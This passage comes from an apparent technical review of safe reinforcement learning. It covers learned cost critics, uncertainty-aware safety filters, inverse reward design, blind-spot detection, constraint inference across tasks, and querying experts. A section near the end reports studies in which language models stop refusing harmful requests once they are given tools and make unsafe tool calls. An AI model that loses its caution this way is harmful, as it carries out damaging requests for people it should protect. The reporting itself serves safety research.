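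Kang and colleagues did not study safety costs, but their result suggests a problem with learning them. Suppose 2% of the robot's recorded steps are violations with a cost of 1, and the rest cost 0. If training minimises squared error, the best constant prediction is the average, 0.02. If the network falls back on this value at the dock edge, the robot drives on, because it stops only above 0.1. The prediction also gives no warning, since 0.02 is a normal output for safe floor. If half the recorded steps were violations, the constant would be 0.5, and the robot would stop at everything unfamiliar. The proportion of violations in the training data could therefore determine whether the robot is reckless or over-conservative in new places.

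Underestimates are a particular problem for cost critics. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, so scoring them all 5 points too low does no harm, but the same error in a cost critic can let dangerous actions pass under the limit. The paper's method trains several critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to their average estimate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the worst case among its critics. Both precautions only help when the critics disagree, and critics trained on the same records might all give the dock edge a cost near 0.02. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) raises the estimated cost near high-cost regions that the agent has already explored, which does not help with a hazard it has never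 met.

### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

Some robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts the results of their actions. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they made the model predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. A safety filter that relies on such predictions can approve driving into the forbidden region.

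Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree, leaving out uncertainty from ordinary randomness. Its safety filter treats strong disagreement as a failure and steers away from it in advance. They set the threshold using conformal prediction, which finds a level of disagreement that familiar runs rarely exceed. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee how many real dangers the filter will catch.

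In one test, a filter trained only on safe drives recognised 95% of unsafe states and allowed 93% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter allowed 85% of safe states.

They also had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions:

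| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, also counting ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last version had the fewest failures but left more than a quarter of its attempts unfinished. Its extra caution reduced failures by far less than it increased unfinished attempts. Seo and colleagues also warn that a world model can be wrong about situations that appear familiar, and this kind of filter may not intervene when that happens.

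### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only grass and dirt paths in mind, but the robot later meets lava. Her reward doesn't mention lava, so a robot that optimizes it literally may drive straight through the lava.

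Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer, Alice, wants, but only in the environments she considered. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her lava-free tests, so its omission doesn't show that lava is harmless.

Let w* be the weights of the reward Alice really wants, w̃ the weights she writes down, and φ(ξ) the feature totals of a run ξ. The model assumes that

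P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp( β E[ w* · φ(ξ) ] ),

where the average is over the runs that w̃ would produce in the training environment, and β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w*. No run in the training environment touches lava, so the lava weight has no effect on the formula. Every lava weight stays as likely as it was before Alice wrote anything.

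Suppose each dirt cell costs 1 unit. The short route crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells, and the long route crosses twelve dirt cells. The robot considers three lava weights equally likely:

| Reward per lava cell | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −12 |
| 0 | −4 | −12 |
| +10 | 16 | −12 |
| Average | −4 | −12 |
| Worst case | −24 | −12 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava, even though it has an estimate of its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning, which picks the route with the best worst case, in this example the long route around the lava.

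The robot has no evidence that would distinguish a hazard from a treasure, so it would avoid the two unfamiliar cells whichever they contained. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid even "a giant pot of gold", and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to a solution. Their planner can also take the worst case separately at each step, which is more conservative because a different reward can be the worst each time. They chose this version because it was more robust to errors in the estimated probabilities.

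In grid worlds where 5% of the test map was lava, the method avoided lava much more reliably than a robot that optimized the reward as written. It also worked when each cell had 50 numerical features, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain, and no single feature identified lava. It did worse when a classifier first labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier can label a lava cell as a target, in which case the planner does not receive the lava's unfamiliar features.

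### Blind spots

The ice in the cold store is a harder problem, because the robot perceives nothing new. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances. The car has no feature for ambulances, so a street with one looks the same to it as a street without one, and it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help, and retraining the car to pull over would make it stop on ordinary streets too.

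Let s be a state as the agent perceives it, and π(s) the action it learned to take there. Let A(x, a) be 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real situation x, and 0 if it is acceptable. Then s is a blind spot if

A(x, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real situation x that looks like s.

The agent learns where its blind spots are from limited expert feedback in the target task, but this feedback is unreliable.

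**State representation noise** arises because the expert judges a real situation, but the agent can only attach that judgement to s, its own representation of the situation. One "unacceptable" label is enough to prove that s is a blind spot, but s could still be one after any number of "acceptable" labels. If 5% of the floors that look dry to the agent are icy, 20 random checks have a 36% chance of missing the ice.

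**Action mismatch noise** arises when the agent watches demonstrations and marks every state in which the expert acts differently from the agent's own plan, even though both actions may be acceptable. Suppose the two differ in 30 states, and the agent's action is dangerous in only 5. Treating every difference as an error finds the 5 dangers but also creates 25 spurious hazards. Ramakrishnan and colleagues stress that an agent that doesn't allow for this noise will be overly conservative and label many safe states as blind spots.

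### Learning when to ask for help

Their method first combines the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm. The algorithm averages each state's labels to get an initial estimate of whether the state is a blind spot. It then estimates how often blind spots and safe states receive each kind of label, uses these rates to update the estimate for each state, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If the expert judges the agent's own actions, a safe state can never receive an "unacceptable" label, so the algorithm fixes that rate at zero.

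A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learns to predict blind spots from the features the agent can perceive, including in states without labels. Blind spots are rare, so the method repeats them in the training data to keep the classifier from labeling every state safe. It uses a held-out 30% of the data to choose a threshold that flags about the right share of states. In the target task, the agent asks the expert what to do whenever the predicted probability of a blind spot exceeds this threshold.

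Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two games with a simulated expert. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The target task adds bad fruit, which the agent can't distinguish from good fruit. The agent loses 100 points for being directly under a bad fruit. In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird through gaps between pipes. In the target task, it loses 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes, but it can't perceive what a pipe is made of.

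They compared three realistic kinds of feedback. The expert could demonstrate the task, demonstrate it and then review the agent's mismatched actions, or watch the agent play and correct its unacceptable actions. These are the results with a lenient expert, who objects only to serious mistakes:

| Feedback | Catcher: F1 score on unseen states | FlappyBird: reward | FlappyBird: how often the agent asked |
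|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| None, never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best, closing 58% of the gap in FlappyBird between never asking and always asking, although the agent asked only 14% of the time. The remaining gap is large for a safety method. With a strict expert, who accepted only the best action, the three kinds of feedback gave similar scores in Catcher, between 0.45 and 0.48. When the expert instead judged the agent's actions in randomly chosen Catcher states, the score was 0.994 with a strict expert and 0.700 with a lenient one. People don't normally give feedback on random states, but the comparison shows that scores depend heavily on which states the feedback covers.

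Demonstrations and corrections cover different states. The Catcher expert moves away from bad fruit early, so demonstrations contain few states near bad fruit. The agent moves towards all fruit, so corrections cover the states where the agent is about to make a mistake.

Reviewing the demonstrations removed false alarms but made the agent less safe. When the agent was still far from a bad fruit, the expert truthfully confirmed that its action was acceptable, though different from the expert's own. The agent then moved closer and reached dangerous states that no demonstration had covered. Without the review, the agent treated the early mismatch as a blind spot and asked for help, and the expert led it away. Its over-conservatism had protected it from a danger it knew nothing about. A designer who removes spurious hazards therefore needs to check whether they were keeping the agent away from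 real ones.

### Do blind spots correlate with visible features?

The classifier can generalise only if blind spots correlate with something the agent perceives. Ramakrishnan and colleagues state this assumption and suggest, for example, that a vehicle's size or colour may help identify an ambulance.

Their games have such correlations built in. Bad fruit falls only on the right half of the screen, and the agent perceives horizontal position. The dangerous copper pipes are close to the ground, and the agent perceives their heights. Good results in these games do not show that real blind spots are as predictable.

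Suppose instead that 10% of the fruit is bad everywhere on the screen, so position doesn't help predict which fruit is bad. By the formal definition, every state in which the agent moves dangerously close to a fruit is a blind spot, so the agent has to ask about every fruit, and nine out of ten questions are unnecessary.

A correlation can also change between places. A classifier that learns to ask for help near large white vehicles will miss a small yellow ambulance in another country, just as the tape rule missed untaped spills. The classifier also needs examples, so it is unlikely to predict a rare danger that never came up during the expert's feedback.

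### Safety lost when the dynamics change

A robot can recognise every hazard and still hit one because it moves differently in the target task. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) train a "guide" policy to explore the source task safely without a task reward. In the target task, a "student" policy learns to reach a goal, and the guide takes over for the rest of a run once the student incurs any safety cost.

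They prove that the guide stays within the cost limit in the target task if it does so under every set of source dynamics within some distance δ. This distance must be large enough to cover all the dynamics the target might have. The proof also assumes that the target's cost limit is at least as loose, that both tasks allow the same actions, and that the agent can translate target states into source states without losing safety information. The last assumption rules out blind spots like the ice. There may also be no guide that is safe over a wide enough range.

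To make guides more robust, Zubia and colleagues trained some with random noise in their actions. They then varied the simulated robot's mass and friction between 0.5 and 1.5 times their original values. The table gives the expected cost under the worst of the 64 combinations:

| Action noise in training | One hazard | Five hazards | Eight hazards and eight movable obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
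| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| Cost limit | 5 | 8 | 25 |

Noise of 0.29 almost eliminated the cost in the simplest task but came with a higher cost in the most crowded one. The figures come from a single batch of guides, so they don't establish which noise level is best, but they show that a guide can satisfy its limit in the source task and exceed it many times over on a heavier or more slippery robot.

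Zubia and colleagues note that a guide that does nothing is safe under almost any dynamics but teaches the student nothing. One guide had low costs across all 64 combinations but was a very poor teacher under some of them. In the task with five hazards, though, a guide trained with noise of 0.29 kept the student almost completely safe from the start when the mass was 1.5 times the original and the friction was half the original.

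Training in many randomly varied simulators does not guarantee safety either, because the usual method limits only the average cost across them. Suppose a robot never falls in 90 simulated buildings but averages 0.5 falls per shift in ten others with slippery floors. The overall average is 0.05, which satisfies a limit of 0.1, but in a real building with a slippery floor the robot would fall at five times the limit. *SPiDR* proves that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics. Its algorithm adds a penalty wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differ. On two real robots, it kept within the cost limit and performed at least as well as ordinary randomised training. The penalty can still make an agent avoid high-reward places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

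### Safety certificates from simplified models

Even a proof of safety may apply only to a simplified model of the machine. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Designers can speed up training with a model in which the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. The real drone needs a second controller to reach that tilt, and it may drift into danger while still tilting.

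Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much of the guarantee survives. If the policy violates the constraint with probability at most δ in the simplified model, then the full system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

1 − δ − L (e₀ + βD) / (1 − α).

Here e₀ is the initial difference between the commanded and actual tilt, and α is the fraction of this error that remains after each step. D is the limit on the total change in the commands, β is the error that each unit of change adds, and L measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's movement.

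For example, let δ = 0.025, L = 0.01, e₀ = 0, β = 1 and D = 5. If half the error remains after each step, the guaranteed probability of safety falls from 97.5% to 87.5%. If 90% remains, it falls to 47.5%, and if 95% remains, the formula gives no guarantee. A designer can compensate by requiring a smaller δ in the simplified model, but this makes the policy more cautious.

Rabiei and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor whose goal lay exactly on the boundary of the safe area, so any overshoot was a violation. They ran the same policy with many settings of the tilt controller, using 100 starting conditions for each. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped (prone to swing past the commanded tilt). The theorem assumes that the simplified model is exact except for the delay in tilting, so it does not cover other omissions, such as unexpected gusts of wind.

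### Caution lost between conversation and tool use

Language models can also lose caution when they move from conversation to using tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same harmful requests in both settings. Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points when the models had tools and instructions to use them. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so a missing feature did not cause the loss of caution. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that, across five models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests each model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect when models could use tools for examining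 images, such as zooming. Among five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the average rate of failing to refuse harmful requests rose from 22.1% to 26.3%.

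## Learning one constraint from several tasks

Many of the mistakes described so far arise because the learner sees an expert do only one task. In the three-route example, "forbid A" and "forbid A and C" both fitted the demonstrations, because route C paid so little that the expert had no reason to take it. A second errand with different rewards can tell the two constraints apart:

| Errand | Route A pays | Route B pays | Route C pays | The expert takes |
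|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 5 | B |
| Second | 10 | 4 | 8 | C |

The second errand shows that route C is allowed, just as the first showed that B is. Route A has the highest reward on both errands, but the expert never takes it, so A stays forbidden.

New tasks can also expose hazards that the first task left hidden, just as a single motorway drive would reveal the vans' speed limit.

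How quickly false constraints disappear depends on where the tasks take the expert. If each new task has an independent 10% chance of taking the expert through a harmless doorway, there is a 35% chance that the expert has not used it after ten tasks, and a 4% chance after thirty.

### One policy per task, one shared constraint

Kim and colleagues extend their constraint game to K tasks. Each task k has its own known reward rₖ and its own expert π_E,k, but the dynamics and the constraint are the same in all of them. The game becomes

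max over c, min over all πₖ, max over all λₖ ≥ 0: Σₖ [ J(π_E,k, rₖ − λₖ c) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖ c) ].

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Discard every candidate cost function under which some expert has a total cost above zero.
2. For each task, train a separate policy to earn as much reward as possible with a total cost of at most zero under the current cost function. Each policy has its own multiplier.
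3. Choose the remaining candidate that maximises the average gap between the policies' costs and the experts' costs, over all tasks and all rounds so far, minus a regularisation term.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the cost function that does best on validation data.

If costs can't be negative, step 1 uses the two errands above to remove every candidate that puts a cost on B or C. In the single-task game, the limit was the expert's own cost. A new task has no expert, so step 2 uses a limit of zero instead.

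In the experiments, the cost function is a neural network with outputs between 0 and 1, trained by regression toward 1 on states from the policies' runs and −1 on states from the experts' runs. If the policies pass through a spot L times and the experts E times, the output with the smallest squared error is (L − E)/(L + E), or zero if that is negative. Suppose the policy for one goal uses a harmless doorway 10 times and the expert for that goal never does. This task's data alone would give the doorway a cost of 1. If experts with other goals use it 30 times and no other policy does, the cost falls to zero. A wall that the policies cross and no expert crosses still has a cost of 1.

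Chou and colleagues also designed their method for a constraint that several tasks share, but it has to sample higher-reward trajectories, which becomes impractical for runs of a thousand steps. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on single tasks. On a position limit for the simulated ant, their own method recovered the limit exactly, while their version of Chou's method had an error of 0.311 and far more violations. That version replaced the trajectory sampling with a search over policies, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the original method performs on the short problems it was built for.

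### The maze with ten goals

The main multi-task test put the ant in a maze, with ten goals in the rightmost column and two starting points on the left. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as 1 unit of constraint violation. The learner had demonstrations for all ten goals and never interacted with the real maze. After one round, its policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks, and after more rounds the learned constraint approximately matched the walls.

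Kim and colleagues then tried other ways of using the same demonstrations:

| Data and method | Learned constraint |
|---|---|
| One goal | False walls that would block more than half of the ten tasks |
| Ten separate constraints, averaged | Did not reproduce the maze |
| Ten separate constraints, highest value in each place | Did not reproduce the maze |
| One constraint from the pooled data | Approximately the real walls |

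Combining finished constraints could fail in several ways. Taking the highest value forbids a corridor if even one of the ten networks marks it as forbidden. Averaging is only slightly more lenient. If three experts use a corridor and the networks for the other seven goals give it a cost of 1, the average is 0.7, above the 0.5 threshold for a wall. Taking the lowest value would open the corridor, but also any real wall that even one network had missed.

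The experiment is good evidence that pooling removes false walls, but weaker evidence about transfer. It evaluated the learner's policies on the same ten goals that had supplied the demonstrations, so it did not test the constraint on a new goal. The results also come from a single maze and three random seeds.

Qadri and colleagues later used this method to study how constraints depend on dynamics, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the same formulation for safety filters. Zhang and colleagues, however, count the method among those whose exploration can be costly or unsafe outside a simulator.

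### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give one condition for recovering the constraint exactly and a weaker one for behaving well on average.

Exact recovery is like working out unknown prices from shopping bills. A policy's total cost is its occupancy measure weighted by the cost of each state and action. An expert who uses up the whole cost limit therefore supplies one linear equation, with the costs as its unknowns. A task with 100 states and 4 actions has 100 × 4 = 400 unknown costs, so the condition requires 400 expert policies, none of them a mixture of the others. (The visit frequencies are not fully independent, since an agent has to reach a state before it can act there. Allowing for this, 300 policies could fix everything that matters under the same dynamics.)

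The experts must also be optimal, and each must be able to get more reward by breaking the constraint. Each must take every possible action in every state at least occasionally. An expert who obeys a hard constraint never takes a forbidden action, so this last requirement limits the result to constraints on average cost.

The weaker condition assumes that the tasks, including future ones, come independently from the same distribution. With enough tasks, the game very probably produces a constraint under which, averaged over tasks,

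excess cost over the expert ≤ (ε̄ + 3ε) T, and reward lost relative to the expert ≤ 2εT.

T is the number of steps in a run, ε̄ shrinks with more rounds of the game, and ε shrinks with more tasks. For N candidate cost functions and a failure probability of δ, the proof requires about (2/ε²) ln(2N/δ) tasks. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,100 tasks. Increasing the candidates to a million would raise this only to about 3,500, but halving ε would quadruple the number of tasks required. Even with 2,100 tasks, the guarantee allows an average excess cost of 0.3 per step, where the highest possible cost is 1.

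Such worst-case figures are usually pessimistic, and ten tasks were enough to reconstruct the maze. The guarantee applies only to the average over tasks, which is a more serious limitation for safety. A robot that is safe on 99 tasks and falls down the stairs on the hundredth may still satisfy the guarantee, which also doesn't cover tasks from outside the distribution.

### Allowing only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

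CoCoRL, a method by Lindner and colleagues, does not require known rewards. It requires demonstrations that are safe but not necessarily optimal, and a list of features whose weighted sums make up the unknown costs. It represents each demonstrated policy by its discounted total of every feature.

Suppose that the features for the delivery robot are minutes at high speed and close passes to people. Ignoring discounting, three safe demonstrators have totals per shift of (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 4). A robot that copies the second demonstrator on half its shifts and the third on the other half averages (5, 2). Its average cost is also halfway between theirs, so it can't exceed a limit that both of them respect. The same holds for any other mixture. Together, the mixtures fill a triangle, the convex hull of the three points, and CoCoRL treats everything inside it as safe:

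fast minutes ≥ 0, close passes ≥ 0, and (fast minutes)/10 + (close passes)/4 ≤ 1.

A new policy with totals of (5, 1) scores 0.75 on the last condition and is allowed, while one with (6, 2) scores 1.1 and is rejected. The rejected policy may be harmless, for example if the true limits are 20 fast minutes and 10 close passes. But the triangle's edge could also be the true limit, since all three demonstrators stay within it. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy outside the hull is forbidden by some constraint that fits the demonstrations, so no set larger than the hull can guarantee safety without further assumptions.

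### When no shared penalty exists

Lindner and colleagues prove that there may be no single penalty that enforces the constraint when subtracted from the reward in every task, even if the learner knows all the rewards. Their counterexample has one state and two actions. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors and may use each at most half the time. It must then split its trips evenly.

| Errand | First door pays | Second door pays | Penalty needed to make them equal |
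|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | The same on both doors |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 higher on the second door |

An even split is optimal only if both doors are equally attractive after the penalty. No single penalty meets both requirements in the last column.

Kim and colleagues reply that the result does not apply to their method, because their method scales the shared cost differently in each task. They are right in this example. If the second door has a cost of 1, a multiplier of 0 on the first errand and 1 on the second makes the doors equal on both errands.

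This solution relies on a single cost function, though. If a third errand gives a reward of 1 for the first door and 0 for the second, the first door must have the higher penalty, but the shared cost is on the second door and a multiplier can't be negative. Each door has its own limit, and a single cost function can represent only one of them. CoCoRL can represent both because it infers one limit for each side of the hull.

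### Safe, but how useful in a new task?

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 possible goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe in the original setting, with new goals, and when the agent's moves changed from partly random to fully reliable. Their reward approached that of the best safe policy with more demonstrations. None of the three comparison methods that infer rewards learned safe policies.

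In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns at a crossroads and then had to go straight. In another test, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. It was safe in both tests and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. But when the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the agent fell back on a controller that waits before the crossroads and earns no reward. Some of its safety therefore came from extreme over-conservatism.

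Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay old behaviour, so it can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. The grid results support them, since picking the best demonstrated policy did exactly as well as CoCoRL until the dynamics changed. When the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the highest reward in the hull is always at a corner, and every corner is one of the demonstrated policies.

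The crossroads test is a partial answer. None of the demonstrators went straight on, and CoCoRL did much better than picking the best demonstrated policy. The hull covered only features for undesired events, so a car going straight could have the same totals as a car making a safe turn. If "went straight on" had been a feature, its total would have been zero in every demonstration, and the hull would have excluded going straight. How well CoCoRL transfers therefore depends on whether the designer has left out harmless features and kept all the dangerous ones.

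The two methods also offer different guarantees. CoCoRL guarantees safety for any new reward, as long as the demonstrators were safe, the features capture the costs and the recorded totals are exact. The variety of the demonstrations affects only how much reward it earns. If the demonstrations are optimal and the new reward comes from the same distribution as the old ones, the lost reward shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate. For a true safe set with 20 corners, the bound requires about 2,400 demonstrated policies for a 95% chance of losing no reward. Kim and colleagues' method can allow behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but its guarantee for new tasks covers safety only on average. Neither team tested the other's method, so there is no direct evidence on which better balances safety and reward.

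### What more tasks leave unresolved

More tasks don't help if the same incidental feature accompanies the hazard in all of them. In the office building, a new errand changes where people walk, but every spill they avoid still has tape on it.

Larger environments also need more demonstrations. Shah and colleagues enlarged a grid from 25 cells to 100 but kept the number of demonstrations at 20. Their method then forbade a slightly larger share of the harmless cells, because the experts covered a smaller part of the grid.

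The choice of tasks can matter more than the amount of data. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) study this for learned rewards in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the choices in every task combine the same few patterns in different proportions, much as commuters differ in how they weigh speed, cost and crowding. Data from one task can then help fill gaps in the data from another.

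To test this, they deleted data from the tasks that were most informative about one pattern in certain states. As a control, they deleted the same number of observations without targeting those tasks. The targeted deletions caused more error, mostly in the chosen pattern, and the error grew as they deleted more. For a constraint learner, this suggests that ten errands along the same corridor may provide little more information than one.

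With 128 tasks and 500 decisions from each, Tran and colleagues measured the correlation between recovered and true rewards in states that a task's own data had missed:

| Environment | Shared patterns | Each task separately |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Navigation through four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommending items | 0.78 | 0.18 |

Pooling the data as if they all came from one task gave poor results because it erased the differences between the tasks. The environments were all synthetic, and the study did not involve learning constraints.

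Pooling demonstrations is more dangerous when the experts obey different constraints. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cars and trucks, which need different following distances. Suppose cars are safe at 20 metres and trucks at 40. The car drivers' data would lead the shared constraint to allow gaps down to 20 metres, so a truck that uses it may follow far too closely. Applying the trucks' limit to everyone would make the cars over-conservative.

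Qiao and colleagues' method first sorts unlabelled runs by type of expert, according to how often each type visits each state and takes each action there. It then infers a separate constraint for each type. They report that it recovered constraints better than earlier methods, on grids and with simulated robots.

The method attributes differences between types of expert to their constraints, whereas Shah and colleagues assume that the experts share the same constraints and differ in their preferences. Recordings of a driver who always keeps 40 metres away could come from a truck driver who has to or a car driver who likes to, so the designer needs other information to tell which assumption is right.

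## Asking an expert which constraints are real

In the three-route example, the expert always took route B, which left two possible constraints, "forbid A" and "forbid A and C". The learner could wait for an errand that happens to tell them apart, or it could ask the expert. Some questions would help much more than others:

| Question to the expert | Answer if only A is forbidden | Answer if A and C are forbidden |
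|---|---|---|
| Can you show me this errand again? | Almost always B | B |
| Which is better, B or C? | B | B |
| Is route C safe? | Yes | No |
| May I open the gate on route C? | Yes | No |
| Can you show me the errand with A and B closed? | C | Stays put |

The comparison can't distinguish the two constraints because B has a higher reward than C under both. Even a comparison of safety alone only ranks the options. If an expert says that a van is safer at 40 miles per hour than at 60, the speed limit could still be 30, 50 or 90. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) therefore treats both the cost function and the cost limit as things to learn. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar range of questions for learning rewards, from asking for a label on one action to asking for a whole demonstration.

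An expert's answer can also replace a risky experiment. If the expert says that a taped dry tile is safe, the robot learns as much as it would from crossing it.

### The value of one question

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a route is forbidden. Avoiding it costs 4, a violation costs 50, and a question costs 1. If the expert always answers correctly, the robot's expected losses are:

| Choice | Expected loss |
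|---|---|
| Avoid the route | 4 |
| Take the route | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Ask, and avoid the route only if it is forbidden | 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 |

With these losses, asking is best when the chance of a prohibition is between about 2% and 75%. Below that range the robot should take the route without asking, and above it the robot should avoid the route without asking. Asking is more valuable if the answer stays valid for later trips. Over 100 trips, always avoiding the route loses 400, while asking once loses 81 on average.

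### Asking which side effects are allowed

The robot may not know how likely a prohibition is. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) study an agent that knows its surroundings and the effects of its actions, but not which changes its user would mind. It sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change (free), those it must leave alone (locked), and those whose status it doesn't know (unknown). It treats unknown features as locked until the user gives permission to change them.

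In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet. Other paths require opening a door, and some of those also require moving one of two boxes. A third box and another door are not on any path worth taking, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. To find the relevant features, the algorithm plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature, and notes which ones the plan changes. It then forbids changes to different combinations of those features and plans again, until no new features turn up.

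The robot may ask only one question, about at most k features. Let u(Q, F) be the value of its best permitted plan after it asks about the features in Q, when F is the set of unknown features that are really free. The maximum regret of Q is

max over Q′ and F: u(Q′, F) − u(Q, F),

where Q′ is any other question about k features. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

For example, suppose a path that is known to be safe takes 20 steps. Crossing the carpet would cut this to 8, opening the door to 14, and opening the door and moving a box to 10. The robot can ask about two features:

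| Question | Worst case | Steps after this question | Steps after the best other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only the door and box are free | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Carpet and box | Only the door and box are free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Door and box | Only the carpet is free | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The robot should therefore ask about the carpet and the door. This rule ignores probabilities, so the robot may ask about a carpet that is almost certainly locked.

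Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. The method always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and was much faster than an exhaustive search for larger questions. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was greatest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, which ones it chose hardly mattered.

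That method assumes that the robot already has one safe plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers a robot that starts with none. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Suppose both routes to a pantry go through the same door, and the probability that the robot is allowed to open it is 0.5. One route also dirties a mat and the other moves a chair, each allowed with probability 0.6. A robot that starts with the feature most likely to be allowed, the mat or the chair, needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the door, it needs only 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes.

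### Corrections over a series of tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an agent that works for the same person on many tasks. Each task has a known reward R, such as one for parking. The person also has a hidden reward θ that stays the same in every task and covers both safety concerns and general preferences, such as courtesy to pedestrians. The person always acts to maximise R + θ.

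If the agent can design the tasks, it can find θ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It lets the expert stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0, and adds a known bonus for staying. Suppose standing on a wet patch has a hidden reward of −0.3. With no bonus the expert leaves, so the hidden reward is at most 0. With a bonus of 0.5 the expert stays, so the hidden reward is at least −0.5. With a bonus of 0.25 the expert leaves, which narrows the range to between −0.5 and −0.25.

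Each demonstration halves the range of possible hidden rewards for every state at once. If all hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find each one to within 0.01, however many states there are. But each demonstration has to reveal what the expert would do from every state, and a single recorded run doesn't show that. The method also measures how large a bonus would outweigh a concern, so it doesn't suit hard constraints, which no bonus should outweigh.

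More often, the agent has to take tasks as they come. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The agent keeps track of a region that contains every θ still possible and acts on the θ at the region's centre. Each correction cuts the region through the centre. Amin and colleagues prove that the agent makes at most

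2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, where d is the number of unknown values in θ. At ε = 0.1, this is about 100 mistakes for three values and 1,060 for ten. They also prove that some sequences of tasks force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d.

These mistakes do little harm if the person reviews each plan before the robot moves. In a more realistic version, though, the robot acts first and the person then demonstrates from the state where it went wrong, which is too late to prevent a fall down the stairs.

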